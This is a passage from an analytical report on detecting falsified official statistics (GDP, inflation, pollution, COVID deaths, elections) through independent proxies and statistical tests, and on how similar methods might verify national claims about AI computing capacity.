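where V is the variance of real changes in light and E is the variance of the measurement errors. If the two are equal, the estimated slope is half the true one. So if the satellites happened to measure light more accurately in autocracies than in democracies, autocracies would have a steeper slope even if every government were honest.

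The relation between light and GDP can also vary with the economy. Gibson and colleagues found a much stronger link in China's big urban areas than in the rest of the country, while in the United States total light is falling even as GDP grows. Roger (2018) found in *Blinded by the Light?* that the relation varies so much between countries that economists should not assume the same slope for every country. Light also explains less than economists once thought. When Gibson and colleagues reran the study that made the method popular, they found that it had credited light with the effect of the year terms. Removing that effect cut the share of changes in GDP that light explained from 77 percent to 21 percent.

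Gibson and colleagues mainly criticise the practice of estimating a slope for whole countries and then applying it to villages or city blocks, which Martinez doesn't do. Drifting satellites and new street lamps are also unlikely to explain why the gap appears when a country loses its aid. The objections do make the exact figure of 35 percent doubtful, and are a strong reason not to apply this average to any one country's growth in any one year.

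### Two answers for China

When Li Keqiang, later China's premier, led Liaoning province, he told an American diplomat that official growth figures were "man-made". He preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. Economists have since used these and other proxies to check China's GDP, but have reached opposite conclusions.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, relied mainly on value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between what they sell and what they buy in. Tax revenue is harder to fake than factory output because a local official who invents it has to find the money. Chen and colleagues assumed that the tax collected from industry rises in line with industry's actual output. After 2009, this tax revenue grew about 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than official industrial output. Industry made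 up about a third of the economy, so replacing its official growth with the growth in tax lowers annual GDP growth by about 1.1 points (3.4 divided by 3).

Correcting wholesale and retail trade in the same way raises the difference to 1.5 points. Lower output also implies less investment, and therefore less construction, which raises the difference to about 1.8 points. On this estimate, growth before inflation adjustment averaged 9.65 percent a year from 2010 to 2016, against an official 11.5 percent. China's National Bureau of Statistics already cuts the totals that provinces send it by about 5 percent. Chen and colleagues concluded that these cuts were about right until 2007 or 2008, when local governments began exaggerating more without the bureau increasing its cuts.

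Two provinces provide a partial test of the method. Officials in Liaoning and Inner Mongolia admitted inflating growth, and the provinces later published GDP figures about 22 and 11 percent lower than those of the year before. Applied to 2015, Chen and colleagues' method correctly identified both provinces as overstating GDP but got the sizes wrong, estimating overstatements of 9 percent for Liaoning and 15 percent for Inner Mongolia.

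Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night-time light to estimate how much weight each of Li's three indicators deserved. Bad weather and ageing satellites cause the errors in light data, while misreporting causes many of the errors in economic data, so the two sets of errors should be unrelated. If so, the indicators that best predict light are also the best guides to true growth. Clark and colleagues compared Chinese provinces from 2004 to 2013 and found that bank loans deserved 59 percent of the weight, electricity 33 percent and rail freight 8 percent.

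The choice of weights can matter more than the data. The growth rates in this example are invented, but they have the pattern of 2015, when lending kept growing and freight fell sharply:

| Indicator | Growth | Equal weights | Weights from light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1% | 33.3% | 33% |
| Rail freight | −10% | 33.3% | 8% |
| Bank loans | 14% | 33.3% | 59% |
| Weighted average | | 1.7% | 7.8% |

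Clark and colleagues turned such an average into a growth rate by measuring how it had moved with official GDP growth between 2005 and 2012. For the last quarter of 2015, equal weights gave growth of 6.3 percent over the year, a little below the official 6.6 percent. The weights from light gave 8.2 percent, with an error range of 7.1 to 9.2 percent.

Most of the disagreement is about bank loans. Chen and colleagues built a second model, which predicted each province's industrial output from light, tax, trade, electricity and rail freight. They left out loans because the relationship between lending and output had changed. In late 2008 the government had let local authorities borrow heavily to fight the financial crisis, and much of the money went into infrastructure. Clark and colleagues found that the link between loans and light was similar before and after the crisis. However, their regression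 includes a term for each year, so it only compares provinces with one another within the same year. It would not have detected lending becoming less productive everywhere at once.

The two groups also trusted different official figures. Chen and colleagues' second model learned the normal relation from 2000 to 2007 data, before the worst exaggeration. Clark and colleagues scaled their results to official growth up to 2012, so if those figures were too high, the group's predictions would be too high as well.

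The use of light data does not explain why they disagree. With light included, Chen and colleagues' second model predicts average growth of 14.9 percent from 2010 to 2013 before adjusting for inflation, slightly more than the official 14.3 percent. The model's results show clear overstatement only from 2014, after the light data had ended.

The tax evidence is the better guide to whether growth was overstated, because faking it costs money and two provinces' admissions also suggest overstatement. It could still mislead if tax collection became less thorough or new exemptions reduced revenue. Clark and colleagues have a good case against the claim, common in the financial press at the time, that China's economy had crashed in late 2015. Their case that it was growing faster than officials reported is weaker because it depends heavily on loan data.

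### Fish that nobody caught

Fisheries scientists have used physical conditions to check another Chinese statistic, the country's reported fish catch. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles world fish catches from the numbers that governments send it. *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends* (Watson and Pauly, 2001) was the first large-scale independent analysis of those numbers, according to Associated Press (2001).

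Watson and Pauly used the FAO's historical records and other data to predict how much fish each part of the ocean should yield. The predictions accounted for conditions such as depth and coral reefs, and for catches in similar waters elsewhere. Newsweek (2002) reported that the predictions matched new catch reports in most places but were much lower than the official numbers in China. Watson and Pauly used the rest of the world's seas as the trusted baseline, as Martinez used democracies.

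A gap like this could mean that China fished its waters unusually hard, but there was also evidence of a motive to exaggerate catches. A Chinese official denied this, saying that fishing was too small a part of the economy to give anyone a reason. But a month earlier, a spokesman for the same ministry had said that local officials used to win promotion for increasing catches, under a policy that had ended two years before.

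The false numbers also affected the world total. In Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*, the marine biologist Jane Lubchenco said that China's reports had made the global catch look stable when it was not. Richard Grainger, who ran the FAO's fisheries data unit, thought the consequences fell mainly on China's own coastal waters, since the country exported little food fish.

China seems to underreport its catches far from home. *China's distant-water fisheries in the 21st century* estimated these catches for 2000 to 2011 from sightings of Chinese vessels around the world and the typical yearly catch of each type of vessel. The official figure was less than a tenth of that estimate, according to *China Estimated to Dramatically Underreport Its Overseas Fishing Catch*. An investigator who expected the official figure to be exaggerated, as China's coastal figures were, would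 have looked for the wrong error.

### Electricity as a proxy for compute

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, whatever their owner says about them, so electricity looks like a natural equivalent of night-time light. The relation is:

electricity = capacity × load × overhead ÷ efficiency

Capacity is the chips' total peak speed, and efficiency is their peak speed per watt at full power. Load is their average power draw as a share of full power, and overhead accounts for cooling and other equipment.

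AI chips use too small a share of a country's electricity for national consumption figures to show whether an official chip total is right. If each of the 2.21 million H100e in China's official total needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and ran at full power all year, together they would need 3.1 gigawatts, or about 27 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That is about 0.3 percent of the roughly 10,000 TWh China uses. If the official total were ten times too high, the missing electricity would be about 24 TWh, less than a hot summer can add to demand for air conditioning. Even if Chinese chips needed three times as much power for the same work, all the chips in the official total would use only 0.8 percent of the country's electricity.

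Figures for data centres alone would give a stronger signal, but they usually come from the government, a state-owned grid or the operators themselves. Officials would also have more reason to alter electricity figures if these became the test of a national AI total. (Outsiders can also measure power and heat at single sites, which a later section covers.)

Even if the electricity figures were perfect, improvements in chip efficiency would change the relation between electricity use and computing capacity. China's reported AI capacity rose by 177 percent in the year to June 2026. If the average chip became 40 percent more efficient over that year, electricity use would rise by only 98 percent (2.77 divided by 1.4 is 1.98). An analyst who saw that 98 percent could not tell whether the report was true or whether capacity had roughly doubled with no gain in efficiency. Differences in load cause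 a similar problem, because idle chips use less power than busy ones but add just as much to the official total.

Martinez could estimate the normal relation between the physical signal and the statistic from 184 countries over 22 years. But few governments publish a national compute total, and no group of countries has AI figures that outsiders have checked and can use as a baseline. China's own past figures are a poor substitute because the series seems to have changed its unit of precision in early 2025.

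| Criterion | Night-time light as a check on GDP | National electricity as a check on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the reporter | High: foreign satellites record the light | Low where the state runs the grid or publishes the figures |
| Cost of faking | High: a country would have to light large new areas | Low: a tiny change to the published total would be enough |
| Size of error | Large for one country, smaller for an average of many | Probably larger than all the electricity China's AI chips use |
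| Direction detected | Both, though most studies look for inflation | Neither, at present scale |
| Cooperation needed | None beyond published GDP | Published figures for both compute and electricity |

Reported AI usage is hard to convert into computing power without details of the model. Companies often count usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number) that it uses. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day therefore needs at least 0.7 EFLOPS if its model uses 30 billion parameters, and at least 7 EFLOPS if it uses 300 billion. An outsider who doesn't know how many parameters the model uses could be wrong by a factor of ten.

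Usage also leaves out the compute that goes into training, and a country's users may rely on data centres abroad. The companies that publish token counts include national champions, which have their own reasons to exaggerate. Independent surveys of users would avoid that problem, but they measure how many people use AI and how often, which is even further from the number of chips. (Estimates of China's compute that start from demand appear in the section on sales and trade records.)

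Chinese provinces might offer a better comparison than countries. The ministry would need to publish each province's AI capacity and the electricity its AI centres used. If provinces bought similar chips, the year terms in a regression would account for most of the improvement in efficiency. Researchers could then look for places where reported capacity grew faster than electricity use, and check whether this happened more often around a change of leadership or while a city was competing to become a computing hub. The comparison would miss any exaggeration common to all provinces, and it would first need a consistent definition of capacity, since some local figures include centres that are still under construction. Inspectors could still use it to decide which data centres to visit first.

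## Repeating the measurement independently

A proxy such as night-time light can only hint that a figure is false, but sometimes an outsider can measure the reported quantity itself. If a government says that prices rose by 8 percent, someone else can collect prices and calculate the rise. The two results may differ for innocent reasons, such as a different choice of shops or instruments, so the outsider has to show that the second measurement is sound.

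### Supermarket prices in Argentina

Argentina's inflation rose above 12 percent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. Officials tried to find out which shops the national statistics office, INDEC, was sampling, according to a timeline in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021). In January 2007 the government took control of INDEC and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index.

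The economist Alberto Cavallo built a replacement price index from supermarket websites. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) describes software that visited the websites of Argentina's largest supermarket and one supermarket each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela every day from October 2007 to March 2011. Each shop's web pages put every price between the same pieces of code, so the software could find the code and copy the number. It followed about 20,000 products per shop.

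Cavallo turned the prices into an index in three steps. For each category of goods, such as milk, the average daily change is

R = [(p₁ today ÷ p₁ yesterday) × … × (pₙ today ÷ pₙ yesterday)]^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the prices of the n products in the category. Multiplying the daily changes together gives an index for the category. The overall index is the average of the category indexes, with each category weighted as in the official statistics. Suppose one kind of milk goes from 10 pesos to 11 and another stays the same. The category rises by the square root of 1.1 × 1, or 4.9 percent. If cleaning products rise by 1 percent and have a third of milk's weight, the two categories together rise by 3.9 percent.

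Results from the other countries showed that the method worked. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00 percent online and 3.19 percent in the matching official categories. The figures were 27.43 and 29.38 percent in Venezuela, but 20.14 and 8.38 percent in Argentina. Argentina's online index more than doubled over the period, while the official one rose by 35 percent.

Cavallo tested several innocent explanations for the gap with INDEC's figures. A second Argentine shop, which sold only online and aimed at richer customers, also showed far higher inflation than INDEC did. The 597 products under government price controls at some point did too, because shops raised prices quickly once the controls ended. Cavallo also rebuilt the official basket of basic foods, which INDEC uses to measure extreme poverty. The basket's price rose by 91 percent based on online prices and 31 percent in the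 official data. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of Argentines in extreme poverty from 2.5 to 6.7 percent.

The official and online rates rose and fell together, and an index built from one-third of the online inflation rate closely matched the official one. Cavallo therefore suspected that officials had left the thousands of individual prices alone and altered the totals at the end, a change only a handful of people would see. This is an inference, but it explains the pattern better than a bad sample would, since a bad sample should also have got the timing wrong.

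The government dismissed private estimates as small and unrepresentative. In February 2011 it sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail if they kept publishing. Most stopped, and seven provinces gave up their own price indexes. Cavallo's data were harder to suppress because the software ran from abroad. A supermarket that put false prices online would have had to sell at those prices.

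The deception continued for nearly eight years after it was exposed, evidently because the consequences were too mild to change the government's mind. Cavallo began publishing independent figures in March 2008, but he dates the deception from 2007 to 2015. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the official index, and launched a rebuilt one in 2016. Cavallo's website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), stopped publishing an index for Argentina in February 2018.

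### Air monitors in China

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof and began publishing hourly readings of PM2.5, particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Beijing did not publish hourly PM2.5 figures until 2012. Before then its official index relied on PM10, which includes larger particles, and averaged readings over a whole day and many places. The embassy's numbers often looked much worse, but some of the gap could be because the two sides measured different things. Readings from one rooftop are also weak evidence of air quality across a city of Beijing's size, and they don't cover other cities.

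China's central government provided a better test when it automated monitoring stations to stop suspected tampering by local officials. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported PM10 just before and after the switch. True pollution levels change from day to day, but there is no reason for them to jump on the date a station gets new equipment. Cities also switched on different days, so a single event such as a national holiday could not explain a jump in all of them. Greenstone and colleagues ran 654 of these comparisons, which economists call regression discontinuity designs.

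Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about 26 percent of the pollution (35 of every 135 micrograms). Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that people had not known how bad their air was. Some of the jump could have come from differences between the old and new instruments, but local officials had a clear motive to tamper with the old ones.

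Officials also found ways to tamper with the new monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) report in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that officials sprayed water near the sensors, and that in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and removed it when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. Cities responded by giving those firms other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

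After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings did not change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the contracts cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of what the reform had achieved in those cities. Cities also punished fewer polluting firms close to the stations. The satellites were much less precise than the ground stations, but neither the cities nor the six firms could influence the satellite readings.

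### Deaths in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, official death counts depended on how many people a country tested and what it counted as a COVID death. A doctor could leave the disease off a death certificate, but hiding the death itself was harder. Researchers therefore used excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes minus the number they would have expected without the pandemic.

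Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected total deaths for 103 countries and territories. For each one they fitted this equation to the years 2015 to 2019:

deaths in week t of year Y = αₜ + β·Y + error

The term αₜ allows for more deaths in winter, and β is the yearly trend. Setting Y to 2020 gives the expected deaths for each week, Bₜ. With Dₜ as the deaths that occurred,

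excess mortality = sum of (Dₜ − Bₜ) from March 2020 onwards

Russia's monthly deaths had been falling by about 2,350 each year, so the expected figure for 2020 was about 7,000 a month below the 2015–2019 average. Ignoring this trend and using the plain average would have lowered Russia's estimated excess deaths over 14 months by nearly 100,000.

| Country | Period ending | Official COVID deaths | Excess deaths | Excess ÷ official |
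|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | April 2021 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| Tajikistan | December 2020 | 90 | 9,000 | 100 |
| Belgium | June 2021 | 25,000 | 16,000 | 0.6 |

Belgium's ratio is below 1 although the country reported COVID deaths accurately, probably because lockdowns also prevented deaths from flu. Karlinsky and Kobak think the largest ratios strongly suggest deliberate misdiagnosis or underreporting. That is reasonable for Tajikistan, but a ratio of 2 or 3 can result from a narrow definition of a COVID death. Peru's ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.0 when the country broadened its definition and revised its past figures. The revision also supports the method, because it shows that most of Peru's excess deaths were from COVID.

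This check is less independent than Cavallo's, since the state also counts the total deaths. It works when one office has a motive to understate COVID deaths while another keeps registering all deaths as usual, but not when there is no register or the government withholds it. When Karlinsky and Kobak asked China's statistics office for monthly or weekly deaths, it said it had no such data. India's office said the data were not available.

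Incomplete registration can hide excess deaths. Suppose 100,000 people die in a country in a normal year and 130,000 die in a pandemic year. If officials register 70 percent of deaths in both years, the records show 70,000 and 91,000, an excess of 21,000 instead of 30,000. If overworked registrars record only 54 percent in the pandemic year, the records show 70,200 deaths, an excess of only 200.

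### Pollution when nobody is measuring

Local governments in democracies also game measurements. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) penalises counties whose air contains too many particles, but many of its monitoring sites took a reading only every sixth day. Monitoring on that schedule cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily readings. The EPA published the schedule in advance, so polluters and local officials knew which days the readings would be taken.

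In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure particles in the air around these sites on every day of the six-day cycle. The air was 1.6 percent cleaner on monitored days. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero after a spell of clean air. The gap disappeared when the EPA retired a monitor, and there was none around sites that took readings every day. Weather and working patterns do not follow that cycle, so they cannot easily explain these results.

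Local governments seem to have helped. Zou looked at 346 cities and metropolitan areas that issue public warnings asking residents to pollute less, and found that a warning was 10 percent more likely on a monitoring day. Nobody had to falsify a reading. Every measurement could be correct and the average would still be too low, because the days in the sample were cleaner than the rest. (Readings that bunch just below a legal limit are another warning sign, which the next section takes up.)

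### Measuring a declared AI cluster

An inspector needs the owner's help to measure a whole cluster. Nobody can read a country's computing capacity off a website the way Cavallo read prices. An outsider can rent a few chips from a cloud company and time a job on them, but that doesn't show how many other chips the company has.

The most direct way to repeat the measurement is to run a timed benchmark. Supercomputer owners run the Top500's test themselves, but an inspector could set the task instead. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending computing problems to a chip at random times and checking both the answer and how long it took. Some of the problems are large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as AI models.

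An inspector could use the same idea to test a declaration of 10,000 H100s. Their combined peak at FP16 is 9.89 EFLOPS. If a well-run job reaches half of that, a task of 1.78 × 10²² operations takes an hour, while 5,000 chips would need two hours. The inspector would choose the inputs on the day of the test, so that nobody could compute the answer in advance, and would make the task too large for part of the cluster to finish in time.

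Smaller shortfalls are harder to prove. A cluster of 8,000 chips running at half its peak and one of 10,000 chips running at 40 percent both take 75 minutes. A fast time therefore proves that the owner has at least a certain capacity, but a slow one may only mean that the software is bad or that the owner ran the job slowly to look weaker. The inspector also needs to make sure that the owner isn't secretly sending part of the work to another site, and to test several sites at once if the owner could move chips between them.

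Sealed meters could run all the time, whereas benchmarks interrupt normal work and cover only the hours when they run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe power sensors and network taps that inspectors could add to existing data centres. They warn that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

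Power is a weak guide to the amount of computing, because the energy an operation needs depends on its precision, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage. If the declared work could plausibly use anything from 80 to 100 kilowatt-hours, an operator could do it with 80 and use the other 20 for something else, and the total would look normal. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much work could be hidden this way. If a cluster can do 100 units of declared work in a given time, then in the worst case a trusted power meter cannot rule out another 116 units of hidden work. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may run at a lower, faster precision. One deceptive schedule hid at least 41 units. Under the strictest conditions, which include letting the inspector re-run the declared work,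 the limit falls to about 6 units.

Electrical signals are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests with a finished model. A program that had learned only those patterns flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches in which the chip was training a model, including when the training was disguised in one of five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

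That experiment used one chip and a small model, and its success depended on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm level from 340 stretches of such work. Adding 18 stretches of training to those 340 reduced detection of one disguise to zero, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would therefore have to watch the chips closely while making the recording.

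Network taps would check the data that enter and leave a site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all this traffic. The inspector keeps only the fingerprints, so the company's data stay private. Later the inspector picks some at random, and the operator has to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks that they match the fingerprints and that the declared work really produces them. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance of catching at least one in k random checks is

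1 − (1 − f)^k

If 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The operator has to store all the traffic, and somebody has to guard the building against unrecorded cables and radio links.

Inspectors could use the same formula to plan random visits to data centres. If a fifth of the entries on a long national register were inflated, ten random visits would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 2 percent were inflated, the chance would be 18 percent. The visits must be unannounced, because an operator with a week to prepare could borrow chips or stop forbidden work, much as American polluters cut back on monitored days. The government would therefore have to agree in advance to let inspectors in at any time. China's experience with its air monitors also suggests barring inspection firms from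 doing other business with the operators they inspect.

Inspectors could then combine the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", which adds up all the work that an operator has declared and inspectors have verified, and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the chips could not also have done a large secret training run. The total is hard to calculate accurately because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper might use 1.5 × 10²⁵.

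| Criterion | Timed benchmark | Sealed power and network meters |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the reporter | Partial: the inspector sets the task, but the owner's machine runs it | High if inspectors control the meters and secure the building |
| Cost of faking | High for inflation, which takes real chips; almost nothing for running slowly | Low for power alone; higher when inspectors also check traffic and re-run work |
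| Size of error | About a fifth in the example above | With a power meter alone, hidden work of up to 116 percent of declared capacity; about 6 percent under the strictest conditions, which include re-running the declared work |
| Direction detected | Inflation | Hidden work at a declared site |
| Cooperation needed | Several hours of the whole cluster's time | Permanent equipment on site, stored data and sample recordings |

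All of these checks start from a list of sites the owner supplies. A company with 15,000 chips could declare 10,000, put the rest in an unlisted building and pass every test. Similarly, a developer can submit one AI model for testing and keep back a stronger one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous AI needs fewer chips, because a small data centre is hard to tell from an ordinary building.

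## Statistical tests of the reported numbers

An inspector who can't enter a data centre may still have the figures its owner reported. People who invent or adjust numbers often leave patterns that honest counting would not produce, and inspectors can look for these patterns without any outside data.

### Benford's law and the Greek deficit

In many collections of real figures, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. According to Harford (2011), in *Look out for No. 1*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb discovered this in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford discovered it again in 1938. Benford's law says that the share of numbers whose first digit is d will be

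share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth produces this pattern. *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) gives the example of a $100 investment that doubles every year. Its value begins with 1 for the first 12 months, with 2 for the next seven months, and with 9 for less than two months. It takes about 40 months to reach $1,000, so it begins with 1 for 30 percent of that time.

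The law fits figures that range over several powers of ten, such as city populations or company sales, but not figures confined to a narrow range, such as the heights of adults. The unit doesn't matter, because a large set of numbers that fits the law still fits it when every number is multiplied by the same amount.

*Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2011) applied Benford's law to figures that European Union members sent to Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. Members had a motive to adjust these figures because EU rules limit deficits and debt. The test covered about 130 values per country per year over eleven years, according to *How Benford's law could have prevented the Greek disaster* (Muller, 2011). Greece's figures were the furthest from Benford's law and were especially odd in 2000, just before it joined the euro. Harford adds that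 the figures from Romania, Latvia and Belgium were also unusual, while those from Portugal, Italy and Spain looked normal.

Auditors had already established that Greece's figures were false. In 2004 Eurostat concluded that Greece had misreported its deficits and debts since 1997, according to *The Greek data crises*. An official report in May 2000 had put the 1999 deficit at 1.6 percent of GDP, which later corrections raised to 5.8 percent, above the 3 percent limit for joining the euro. In October 2009 a new Greek government raised its deficit forecast for that year from 3.7 to 12.5 percent. The European Commission then accused the Greek authorities of "deliberate misreporting", as EUobserver reported in *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010). A test of first digits could not have identified the misreported items, which included hospital debts and EU grants, according to Neos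 Kosmos.

Muller's argument that the test could have served as an early warning is plausible, but Rauch and colleagues ran it after the scandal, when everyone knew which country should come first. The result for 2000 alone is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Cano-Rodríguez, 2025) calculates how many false numbers a set must contain before a standard test would be expected to detect them, assuming that the false numbers begin with each digit equally often. Its results imply that about a third of one year's 130 values would have to be false, compared with about 11 percent of the 1,430 values from all eleven years.

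A second study by the same group, *Deficit versus social statistics* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2014), improved on the first by comparing each country's deficit data with its social security statistics, which governments had less reason to alter. The deficit data were further from Benford's law in all but one of the 27 member states. This could mean that misreporting was widespread, although even honest deficit data may fit the law less well than social security statistics do.

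### Round percentages in Russian elections

Russia publishes election results for each of its roughly 95,000 polling stations. In *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (2014), Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov suspected that officials who invented results would aim for appealing percentages, such as a turnout of 85 percent. They counted the stations in seven national elections between 2000 and 2012 where turnout or the winner's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number.

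By chance, about a tenth of turnout figures and a tenth of winners' shares would fall that close to a whole number. The share of stations with at least one of the two would then be 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. But small stations distort this estimate: if a station has exactly 100 voters, every possible turnout is a whole percentage. Kobak and colleagues therefore simulated each election:

1. For a station with V registered voters and a reported turnout of p, they drew a random number of voters from a binomial distribution. This is the same as letting each of the V people vote with probability p.
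2. They drew the winner's votes in the same way.
3. They counted the stations with a whole percentage and repeated the whole process 10,000 times.

In a station with 1,000 voters and a turnout of 60 percent, the simulated turnout typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points. This is enough to smooth out any cluster at whole percentages while preserving the overall pattern of the election results.

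The real counts for 2000 and 2003 were within the simulated range. In every election from 2004 on, the real count was higher than in all 10,000 simulations. The excess was around 1,000 stations, except in 2008, when it was almost 2,000. The extra stations clustered at whole percentages above 70, especially multiples of five. Elections in Germany, Spain and Poland had no excess, and Russian elections had none at half percentages such as 80.5.

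Officials rounding their ballot counts could not have caused the excess. The stations' paper reports list ballot counts, not percentages, so for a station with 974 registered voters to reach 70 percent, someone had to work out that it needed to report 682 ballots. When Kobak and colleagues removed the stations whose counts ended in zero, most of the excess remained.

This is strong evidence that officials falsified results, but it doesn't show how many votes they changed, because some false results won't be whole percentages and some ballots at a station with a false result are real. The test also can't identify which stations reported false results, because so many accurate results are whole percentages by chance. It does narrow the search, because 15 of Russia's 83 regions, with about 30 percent of the voters, accounted for nearly all of the excess.

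### Pollution readings just below the limit

Chinese cities once had a strong reason to report air just clean enough for a "blue-sky day", which required an air pollution index no higher than 100. Cities where at least 85 percent of days qualified earned all 20 points for air quality in a national assessment, and those with less than 30 percent earned none. Between those levels, each extra day was worth about a tenth of a point. Officials' promotions depended partly on such results.

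Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. They tested whether the number of readings dropped suddenly at the limit by estimating

θ = ln(f₊) − ln(f₋)

where f₊ is how common readings are just above the limit and f₋ is how common they are just below it. If a city reports 120 days just below and 80 just above, θ is ln(80/120), or −0.41. Honest readings should give a value near zero.

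Ghanem and Zhang tested the pollution measurements rather than the index calculated from them, because the index could mislead. Its formula changes slope at certain levels. For sulphur dioxide, this makes index values about three times as common just above 100 as just below, even if nobody has falsified a reading.

For PM10, the particles that caused most of the missed blue-sky days, 61 cities had a significant drop at the limit. Chance alone would produce five or six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. Ghanem and Zhang found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. Officials had little reason to alter those readings, because the two gases rarely kept a city from having a blue-sky day.

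Some cities temporarily closed factories to reach their targets, which does clean the air. The closures would make readings bunch somewhere below the limit, but wind and weather make pollution too hard to control for a city to stop exactly at it. A sudden drop in the number of readings at the limit is therefore more suspicious than bunching. Still, a city could cause such a drop without inventing any readings. A daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of data, so the city could blame faulty equipment and discard the worst hours.

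The amount of manipulation is harder to estimate. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that between 4 and 16.8 percent of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year were manipulated. The test would not detect a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because this would not create a drop at the limit. Reported PM10 jumped 35 percent when China later automated its monitors, which suggests that officials had understated pollution on many other days too.

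### Honest numbers that fail and false ones that pass

Deckert and colleagues argue that Benford's law is useless for detecting election fraud. Polling stations are often similar in size, so their vote counts don't range widely enough to fit the law. For example, if two candidates are nearly tied in districts of 100 to 1,000 voters, the most common first digits are 4, 5 and 6. Some researchers therefore test the second digit, which should average 4.187 under Benford's law.

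Deckert and colleagues simulated elections in which people voted for the candidate closest to their views. To simulate fraud, they then moved up to 30 percent of the loser's votes in each district to the winner. They compared the second-digit test's success rate to a coin toss. When districts varied in size, the test wrongly flagged 34 percent of the honest vote counts and missed 60 percent of the fraudulent ones.

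In *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* (2011), Walter Mebane, the political scientist who developed the second-digit test, objects that the simulation used bell-curve distributions. Their second digits don't generally follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to do badly. But he agrees that a mean second digit different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. Los Angeles had large departures from that value in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections, and no reasonable person thinks that massive fraud went unnoticed there.

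In Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, for example, the Supreme Court annulled the November runoff after an official testified that 1.1 million votes had appeared from nowhere for Viktor Yanukovich. The average second digit of his county totals was 4.37 in November and 4.28 in the much cleaner December rerun. With 755 counties, chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.1, so the test could not distinguish the two votes.

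Careful fabricators can also pass a Benford's law test. Harford notes that the monthly returns reported by Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, were compatible with the law. Anyone with a spreadsheet can produce numbers from 100 to 100,000 that follow it by raising 10 to random powers between 2 and 5.

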